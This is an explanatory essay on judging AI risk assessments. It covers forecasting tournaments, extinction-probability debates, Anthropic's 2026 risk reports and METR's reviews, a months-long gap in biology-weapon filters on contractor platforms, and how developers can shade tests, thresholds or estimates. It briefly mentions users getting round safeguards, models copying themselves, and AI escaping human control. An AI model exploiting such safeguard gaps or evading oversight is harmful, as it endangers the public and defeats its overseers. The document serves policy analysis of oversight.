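The record of 300 cases favours 0.1% over 1% by about 15 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now be about 94% sure that the lower figure is better. But nobody has 300 independent cases for testing forecasts of an AI catastrophe. There is only one world, and its years are not independent because models and safeguards carry over from one to the next. A single year without a catastrophe favours 0.1% over 1% by only 1.009 to 1. Separating 0.01% from 0.1% as clearly as in the example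 would take about 3,000 cases.

Forecasters' results on ordinary questions would also outweigh the difference. Over the 300 cases in which nothing happened, the total squared error of the assessor who said 1% is about 0.03 higher than that of the one who said 0.1%. A forecaster can reduce their error by more than twice that on a single question by saying 70% instead of 60% about something that happens. The assessor who exaggerates rare dangers tenfold could easily have the better overall score.

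Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the same point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One reports them exactly, and the other does too, except that they never go below 1%. Each would have to make about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

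Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get easier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, they would need far fewer, by a rough calculation about 100,000 under either score. But IARPA's tournament had only about 500 questions in four years.

### What forecasters have said about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call it the best exercise of its kind, report its estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters said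 1% or less.

The tournament also asked about the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what in fact happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
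| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four, but across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate. They expected too much progress in climate technology, for example. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen. A rule that never predicts unlikely events will look accurate in most years, but it would be useless as a warning.

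The correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks was close to zero. These records therefore don't help a policymaker choose between 3% and 0.38%, although the organisers had hoped they would show whose long-term estimates to trust.

Discussion didn't settle the matter either. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. (The 25% and 0.1% that Lohn used to illustrate belief and plausibility are 250 times apart.)

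Waiting will not quickly bring the two groups' forecasts together. If each group spread its risk evenly over the years to 2100, the concerned group would expect about a 0.3% chance of catastrophe each year. Ten years without a catastrophe would then favour the sceptics' forecast by only 1.03 to 1. The concerned group may well think that most of the risk comes later, when AI is more capable, in which case those ten years would favour the sceptics even less.

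### When the forecaster is an AI

AI systems can now estimate probabilities almost as well as the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the latest round, the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

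The Forecasting Research Institute came to a similar conclusion using different questions. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by their accuracy. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction websites, which often concern one-off events. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those superforecasters would have done on newer questions.

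Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison for this reason. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It says AI has not matched its forecasters in its client work, though on a small sample. It also cites Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin". That was true in 2025, but the two most recent rounds don't support it.

AI forecasting weakens one practical argument for qualitative verdicts, that good percentages take too much skilled labour. An agency could ask for hundreds of AI forecasts in an afternoon and update them daily. It would still have to choose its forecasters carefully, because a team of all 274 bots in the summer round did far worse against the professionals than the ten best did. AI's success on ordinary questions also doesn't show that it can estimate the chance of extinction. AI forecasters lack past cases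 to learn from, just as human forecasters do, and nobody can check their answers to such questions any sooner.

### Should extinction estimates inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction from AI, though not to people making such forecasts as research. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster's estimate of, say, 3% doesn't provide one.

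Narayanan and Kapoor look for something that could convince a sceptic to accept a numeric probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can point to thousands of past accidents, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe either, but they have observed many small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. There is no comparable theory of how AI might escape human control. The only remaining evidence is the forecaster's own record, which can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave in writing, they found speculation that anyone might offer and no quantitative models.

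They also argue that the estimates are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on an event that happens but only a very small one for an overestimate, so a forecaster with a wide range of plausible values should report one near the top.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends numeric probabilities, and is the personal view of someone who worked as a product manager at Metaculus. One argument is that percentages let people see exactly how they disagree. For example, you might put the risk of extinction at one in a million while I put it at 10%. You might also think there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, and that if it happened, your estimate would rise to one in a thousand. I might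 think the attack has an 80% chance and would raise my estimate only to 10.2%, because I already expected it.

The example works even better than Hickman intended, because your numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand risk if it happens, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk you started with. My figures are consistent if my estimate would fall to about 9.2% without an attack. If we had said "negligible" and "serious", neither of us could have found the mistake.

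Hickman's other main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, commentators wrote that Russia "probably" wouldn't attack, or simply that it wouldn't, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The percentages showed the rising danger more clearly than the commentary did. But Hickman picked this case knowing how it ended, and the question had a yes-or-no answer that would be known within about a year.

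This reply does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim. Nobody has shown that any person or method can estimate the chance of extinction from AI to within a factor of ten, and the 2022 tournament's results suggest that ordinary forecasting skill doesn't help. Hickman's suggestion to trust people more on long-term risk if they have been right about AI in the short term is sensible in principle, but the accuracy check found no such pattern in the answers available so far.

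Some of their other claims are weaker. They say that if anyone's estimates of extinction deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, but AI's progress has since surprised the superforecasters more than the other group. The argument about the scoring rule doesn't show that estimates are biased. A forecaster torn between 0.01% and 5% gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the two, which is also the number needed to calculate expected loss. People's reasons for entering the field may well bias them, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how much. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the principle that those who want restrictions must prove their case. That principle is about how governments should act and isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

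They also rely on likelihoods themselves, writing that policies to restrict AI development are "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. Hickman asks by how much, and a reader who commented on their essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides' claims. If the evidence is too weak to support 3%, it is hard to see how it could support a confident judgment about whether a policy raises or lowers the risk.

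Hickman's argument that numbers help people reason also holds. Even a reader who doubts that 10% is accurate can find it useful to know that someone who gives that estimate expects an attack on the power grid and someone else doesn't. Hickman agrees that the exact spread of extinction estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The two sides are therefore closer on what policymakers should ask for than the titles of their essays suggest.

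### Questions that can be answered in time

The invented biology assessment contains one question of the useful kind, which is how soon a model will reach the threshold of 70. It also contains a question about an attack, and people often attach a question about extinction to the same debate. A forecaster can put a percentage on all three, but a policymaker can learn very different amounts from the results:

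| Question | When the answer comes | What it shows about the forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will the developer's next model score at least 70 by 31 December 2027? | In about a year | A good deal, if there are many such questions |
| Will someone use the present model to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people by then? | In about a year, and very probably "no" | Very little, because "no" fits both 0.02% and 2% |
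| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | In 2100, unless the answer is "yes" | Nothing that could help anyone decide |

A forecasting question can have a clear answer that is of little use to a policymaker. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined matching human intelligence as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought that exam results were almost no evidence of whether AI could replace workers, let alone endanger anyone.

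Some near-term results can at least shift the weight given to rival groups of forecasters. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that outcome.

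Conditional forecasts can connect a near-term question to a more distant danger. IARPA's tournament included 72 of them, such as the chance of a North Korean nuclear test if the United Nations did or did not extend its sanctions list. The organisers scored only the half of each forecast whose condition came true. The biology experts' forecast of a 1.5% chance of a major epidemic if AI matched top virologists was also conditional. Its condition has already come true, but it will be much harder to tell whether 1.5% was a good estimate, because even a 1.5% risk every year would leave about an 86% chance of ten years without one.

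## Whether an assessor can be shown to be wrong

It may take decades to learn whether 1.5% a year was a good estimate of the risk of a major epidemic. Other conclusions about AI can turn out to be wrong within weeks, when another team repeats a test or a company finds a flaw in its safeguards. Whether outsiders can then show that the assessor was wrong depends largely on what the assessor wrote down.

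### What would count against each conclusion

The invented biology model scored 62 against a threshold of 70. An assessor could draw any of these conclusions about it:

| Conclusion | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| The model has not reached the threshold | Another team gets a score of 70 or more, or users get the model to do what the threshold describes |
| We cannot rule out that it has reached the threshold | Proof that the evidence available at the time did rule it out |
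| The risk is "low", with no definition of "low" | Almost nothing |
| There is a 2% chance of an attack by the end of 2027 | No single outcome |
| A long series of dated probabilities | A poor score |

The verdict "not reached" is the easiest to refute. If an outside team gave the same model ten times as much computing and the model scored 74, the developer would have to explain the difference, and might reply that the team used tools that did not exist when the developer ran its own test. Outsiders can check a verdict more easily if the developer states how much computing it allowed and how much improvement in tools it tried to anticipate.

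"Cannot rule out" is much safer for the assessor because it stays true even if the model later proves to be far below the threshold. The verdict does have drawbacks for developers, though. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

An undefined "low" is compatible with any outcome, because after a catastrophe the assessor could say that low risks sometimes come true. An assessor who had given a single forecast of 2% could say the same, although the catastrophe would favour a forecast of 20% over theirs by 10 to 1. With a long series of percentages, anyone can check whether the risks put at 2% came true about 2% of the time. To check a series of "low" verdicts, they would first have to decide how often a "low" risk should come true.

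Forecasters also have ways to avoid admitting a mistake. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two common defences, which are to say that the predicted event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A date and a clear definition of the event make both defences harder to use.

### How Canadian analysts' forecasts were scored

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts put a number beside each probability word, chosen from nine set values between 0 and 100%. The finished reports left the numbers out, so policymakers saw only the words.

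Many judgments dropped out before the scoring:

| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts with no "if" attached | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the main analysis | 1,514 |

The forecasts without numbers used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to translate into numbers. Two experts from outside the unit then worked out what had happened in each case. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear answer, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough.

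The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.240. Counting every "could" and "might" as 50% raised the analysts' score only to 0.097.

The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found they could greatly improve their calibration by making them more extreme, for instance changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. This cut the typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency from about 13 percentage points to under 5. But the same correction changed 10% to zero, and it would be reckless to treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as zero. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. In a follow-up,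 *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence again after translating the probability words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers.

The questions may have been easy. A reply, *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), pointed out that more than half of the forecasts had a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01. Experts had also rated the questions' difficulty after the event, when hindsight could affect their ratings. A good score means more if it can be compared with other people's scores on the same questions, because some things are easier to forecast than others, such as the weather in Phoenix compared with St Louis.

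No AI developer or evaluator appears to publish a scored record of its risk judgments. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy either. AI assessors could start by scoring judgments that have a deadline. For example, Britain's cyber security centre has published several judgments about 2027 using an official probability scale, so anyone could score them after that year ends.

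Researchers can score even reports that use words without a scale. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018) describes a method in which analysts read the forecasts and assign probabilities to them. An AI company with a poor score could still object that the analysts misunderstood what it meant by "low".

### A "very low" rating without enough evidence

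Outsiders can find fault with the evidence for a conclusion without waiting to see what happens. METR did so in May 2026, when it accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating of the risk from automated research but not the evidence behind it.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

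Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or since become more doubtful about the model. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but warned that people may feel pushed towards reassuring answers when a company questions only those who gave worrying ones. It also criticised the survey's wording, which referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

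The argument also had a gap. Anthropic had said the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its overall direction.

A credible public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field would have counted against Anthropic's claim about what the model could do. It's much harder to think of an event, short of a catastrophe, that would have counted against the verdict of "very low" risk.

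The survey question was close to a proper forecast because it had a three-month deadline. If the staff had given percentages, and Anthropic had decided in advance how to settle the answer, Anthropic could have scored the forecasts by the time METR's review came out.

### The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters

Anthropic itself found the problem with another of its February ratings. In August it concluded that the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons had been "low" in February, not "very low" as it had said at the time. It did not raise its rating for new kinds of weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

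The revision followed the discovery that, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly, and Anthropic thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

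A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of suspicious exchanges, so Anthropic had to use another Claude model to search the raw transcripts. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's safeguards, and 62 came from neither.

A number would have shown the size of the error better than a change from "very low" to "low". In the invented chain of steps to a biological attack, ten attackers use the model, and 1% of those who get past its safeguards succeed. Suppose the filters stop 99% of attackers, which makes the chance of an attack about 0.1%. If one attacker in twenty can get a contractor's unfiltered access, the share who get past the safeguards becomes:

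0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

The chance of an attack rises to about 0.6%. A small hole can multiply the risk by six when the filters are otherwise very good.

But a figure of 0.1% in February would not have revealed the hole in the safeguards. A specific claim about them, such as "the filters cover everyone outside the company", would have been false the day Anthropic published it, whatever happened later, though someone would still have had to check it. METR had reviewed other parts of the February report but not its sections on weapons, and outsiders learned the details because Anthropic disclosed them.

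Anthropic did publish numbers for one weapons risk in August, and they gave a critic something definite to dispute. They concerned well-resourced groups that might develop a weapon much worse than Covid-19. As Mowshowitz reports them, Anthropic put the chance that each group would try at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Mowshowitz thinks the first and last ranges are too low, and asks how many groups Anthropic had in mind. The arithmetic suggests ten:

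10 × 1% × 1% × 5% = 1 in 20,000

10 × 10% × 10% × 20% = 1 in 50

These match the lowest and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz mentions. Nobody could have worked out the number of groups from the word "unlikely".

### Why people prefer vague words

If an analyst correctly gives each of 20 unrelated events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will happen. When one does, people will probably ask why the analyst didn't predict it, even though the estimate was correct.

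The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but the public doesn't. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an analyst who made no mistake except missing World War III should not expect praise. They also describe how agencies warn more readily after being blamed for missing an attack, and less readily after being blamed for a false alarm. These reactions change how often agencies warn without making them better at telling real threats from false ones.

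Vague words protect an assessor from both kinds of blame, because "could happen" fits either outcome. For a 2005 book on political experts' forecasts, Tetlock had to promise his 284 participants anonymity to get them to cooperate. The Canadian analysts, who had to defend their work to managers and officials, were more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more for policy, with a median shortfall in confidence of about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the others. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to professional caution, though the analysts weren't simply playing safe, since they seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that agencies may be worsening underconfidence by training analysts to avoid overconfidence while virtually ignoring the opposite mistake.

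Officials have their own reason to prefer vague words. A minister who read that there was "a 10% chance" of an attack and did nothing may have to defend that decision at an inquiry. If the assessment said only that one "may" happen, the minister can more easily argue that nobody gave a clear warning.

A capability threshold gives outsiders something firmer to check, if the company has said what it will do when a model crosses it. They can compare the test result and the company's actions with its promise, without having to prove that the risk was high. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing looks harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the crossing shouldn't count. He expects companies to change the threshold instead, but also to act on an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed it.

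A promise without a threshold is harder to enforce. In August, Anthropic discussed one way a model might cause harm and wrote that it "would invest the resources necessary if required" to limit the damage. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to say when that investment would be required and what the company would then do.

### Side forecasts

An assessor could publish a set of smaller forecasts beside the main conclusion. Each would have a deadline, a rule for settling the answer and a percentage, and an outside organisation would score them in public. For the invented biology model, they might look like this:

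| Question | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Will an outside team get a score of at least 70 from this model within six months? | 10% |
| Will the developer's next model score at least 70? | 75% |
| Will outside testers find a way past the biology filters within 90 days of release? | 40% |
| Will an audit find that some outside users had unfiltered access for more than a day this year? | 5% |
| Will the developer raise its rating of the weapons risk within a year? | 15% |

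A surprising answer would show which part of the assessment needs to be rechecked. If the outside team got 74, for example, the problem would be in the developer's testing. An audit like the one in the fourth question could have revealed the gap in Anthropic's filters months earlier.

A small number of forecasts might be enough to reveal a serious bias. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance to each of 20 independent events, and six of them happen. If 10% were the right probability for each event, the chance of six or more happening would be about 1%.

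Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people who disagree should make "reputational bets", in which they agree beforehand how a result would change their confidence. Assessors and their critics could do this before a new round of tests. Anthropic and METR, for example, could each state what results would make them change a rating from "low". Tetlock and colleagues expect public scoring to make people more careful about their claims, though they were writing about psychology and public policy, not AI.

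Forecasts on related questions can't show whether an assessor is right about a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their long-term estimates. A reassuring forecast can also come true and still mislead. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a forecast that China and Japan will not have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date, which could come true even if only one nervous officer's decision prevented a fight. Scorers should therefore also record near misses, such as an attempted attack that failed only because a supplier refused an order.

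An assessor who chooses the questions can pick easy ones, so it would be better for outsiders to choose them and for rival forecasters to answer them too. Companies can also influence the answers, even if they don't deliberately bias their forecasts. A developer that estimates a 40% chance of someone getting past its filters may then strengthen them, which may prevent the event even though 40% was a fair estimate at the time. A developer that doesn't look for gaps in its filters will also find fewer of them.

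The scorer also needs to be free to publish a bad result. Anthropic could have vetoed both METR's May review and its October one. METR wants companies to keep only the right to redact sensitive information. Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future work with Anthropic to be under different terms.

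## How each format can be manipulated

A company that can veto an unfavourable review can control what policymakers read. It can also do this in less obvious ways, most of which don't involve saying anything false. Someone giving a verdict can adjust the threshold or the test, while someone giving a probability can adjust the question or slightly lower the estimate. People acting in good faith make the same adjustments for good reasons, so outsiders often can't tell whether an adjustment is manipulation.

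### Testing until the answer is "no"

Suppose a model's true ability on the invented biology test is 72, so the correct verdict is "reached". With a standard error of 5 points, one run of the test still has about a 34% chance of giving a score below 70. If the developer runs three versions of the test and reports only the lowest score, the chance of "not reached" is:

1 − (1 − 0.345)³ ≈ 72%

The developer may have a good reason for dropping the other two results, such as a leaked question or a marking error, but people look harder for errors in results they dislike.

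The number of attempts a model is allowed also affects the result. A model that solves a task in 40% of single attempts will solve it at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. An attacker can try as often as they like, so an assessor who allows only one attempt will understate the danger. Readers can't tell from that choice alone whether the assessor wanted a low score or was short of time.

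The safety margin is the least visible of these choices. The developer in the example wanted a warning whenever the chance that a model had reached 70 was above 5%, which set the warning threshold at a score of 61.8. If the developer tolerated a 20% chance instead, the threshold would rise to 65.8, and the model that scored 62 would no longer trigger a warning.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself more discretion in assessing its models. It replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also replaced some exact rules, including its sixfold safety buffer, with general ones. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. These are good reasons, but the changes also made it harder for outsiders to show that the company had tested too little.

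### Two thresholds that changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds between February and July 2026. The old wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and the new wording is in the version in force since July:

| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | A model could squeeze two years' worth of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one | Models could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, compared with two baselines | To remove an ambiguity, and to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" |
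| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | A model could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support; damage "far beyond" Covid-19 | A model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds; damage comparable to Covid-19 or worse | To "better track the threat model of concern" |

Anthropic changed the research threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* twice. After readers pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. The April version compared progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. The July version added a second baseline, the fastest sustained rate the company had seen without such help, and progress now has to be double each baseline.

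The second baseline can only make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose the fastest past rate was 1.0, and researchers would now reach 0.7 without AI, because good ideas are getting harder to find, and 1.5 with it. The multiple is then 1.5 / 0.7, or about 2.1, under the April wording, which is enough to meet the threshold, but 1.5 / 1.0, or 1.5, under the July wording, which is not.

Anthropic gave a serious argument for this. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady, and the threshold was meant to detect acceleration. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

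The timing was awkward, though, because the July version took effect a week before the cut-off date for the models in the August risk report, which concluded that research had not yet doubled in speed. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Anthropic let METR review this section of the August report anyway, which counts against the suspicion that it was trying to avoid outside review.

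The weapons change has drawn sharper criticism. The Next Web noted that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may give significant help to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, the same finding might well have meant that they met the threshold. The new threshold requires a more capable model, but it also covers more weapons, which the critics' comparison leaves out. The old threshold covered only weapons far worse than Covid-19, while the new one includes weapons about as bad.

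According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called the change to the CB-2 threshold a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. That description seems too modest for a change that could turn a verdict of "reached" into "not reached".

After both changes had taken effect, Mowshowitz wrote that he expects companies to modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore a crossing, if the crossing seems harmless. The changes fit that view, but they also fit companies learning that their definitions were vague. People tend to discover this when a model gets close enough for the details to matter, so honest corrections and convenient ones come at about the same time.

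A longer record is slightly better evidence, and Anthropic's is mixed. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in 2025. But it also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without help, so that reaching it would prompt more tests instead of stronger safeguards. In May 2025, eight days before it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring those protections to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

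Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have a large say in both the rules and the verdicts. They propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the officer is in charge of carrying out, and give final approval to the risk reports. The board must approve any change to the policy.

### The colour-coded terror alert

From March 2002 to April 2011, the US government rated the threat of terrorism with five colours: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. It published no criteria for moving from one to the next, and the national rating never fell below yellow, which meant "elevated".

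Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in his memoir *The Test of Our Times* (2009) that he was pressed to raise the terrorism alert level after Osama bin Laden released a video a few days before the 2004 presidential election. He recalled that the attorney general, John Ashcroft, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, argued strongly for raising it, without success. Ridge thought the evidence didn't justify the change, and wondered whether the argument was about security or politics.

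Other officials denied that politics had played any part, and Ridge later said he wasn't second-guessing his colleagues. A new video from bin Laden was a plausible reason for concern. Nobody had written down what evidence justified orange, so there was no standard for checking either side's view. The system that replaced the colours in 2011 issues alerts about particular threats, with expiry dates.

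### One risk, many numbers

A probability seems to leave less room for this, but its author can choose the question. Suppose the invented 2% chance of a biological attack is a yearly risk, and the model has 100 million users. All of these figures describe the same danger:

| What the figure describes | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| An attack within ten years, at the same yearly rate | 18% |
| An attack within a year | 2% |
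| An attack within a month | 0.17% |
| An attack by a given user within a year | 1 in 5 billion |

A developer seeking approval would prefer the last two, and a campaigner would prefer the first. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study made such a choice when its summary gave the annual risk to an individual.

The author can also leave out scenarios. A developer might estimate the risk from novices who follow a model's instructions from start to finish, and omit trained teams who need help with one step. The estimate could be sound and still cover only a small part of the danger.

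The choice of experts can also change a numeric estimate. The concerned and sceptical groups put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%, respectively. A panel with five people from each group would have an average estimate of about 10%. With nine sceptics and one concerned member, the average falls to 2.1% and the median to 0.12%. Whoever picks the members and the method of averaging can therefore change the result more than 80-fold without anyone on the panel misstating their beliefs.

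### What it costs to shade an estimate

The forecaster can also just report a lower figure. Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any model with a yearly risk above 1%, and a forecaster believes the risk is 1.2%. If the forecaster reports 1%, the expected Brier score gets worse by the square of the difference:

(0.012 − 0.010)² = 0.000004

Saying 60% instead of 70% about a single event that happens adds 0.07 to the squared error, 17,500 times what the shading adds on average. If the forecaster's contract deducted $1 million per point of Brier score, the shading would cost $4 on average. Almost any stake in the approval, including the hope of being hired again, is worth more than that. Even shading 5% down to 1% would add only 0.0016 on average.

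A logarithmic score would impose a larger but still trivial expected penalty, about 0.0002. The forecaster would not be found out from the outcomes either. If the true risk were 1.2%, it would take an average of about 14,000 independent cases for the results to favour 1.2% over 1% by 15 to 1.

A forecaster can bring a numeric estimate under a limit without being dishonest. A risk model with four rough inputs might support anything from 0.2% to 16%. Someone who first gets 1.2%, and knows that the limit is 1%, can easily find an input that now looks too pessimistic.

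An author giving a verdict may be tempted to shade it when a model scores 71 on a biology test with a threshold of 70, just as a forecaster may be tempted to shade a probability close to a sharp limit. Another team can check the score by rerunning the test, but it can't measure what the forecaster really believed.

### Managers, engineers and the space shuttle

The best-known gap between official and private risk estimates concerns the space shuttle. In January 1986, Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and wrote in an appendix to its report that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher probabilities, and the managers gave the very low ones.

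A risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. This was hard to believe, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or that they may have sincerely believed the figure because they were so out of touch with their engineers.

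NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million. A few decades of flights were enough to refute an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, but they could not have revealed that someone had lowered an estimate from 1.2% to 1%. Because the managers had stated a number, even before the second accident Feynman could show that it was absurd.

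### When the company controls the evidence

An outside reviewer can catch some of these adjustments, but only with access to the evidence. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

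Brinsa writes that METR controlled the methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

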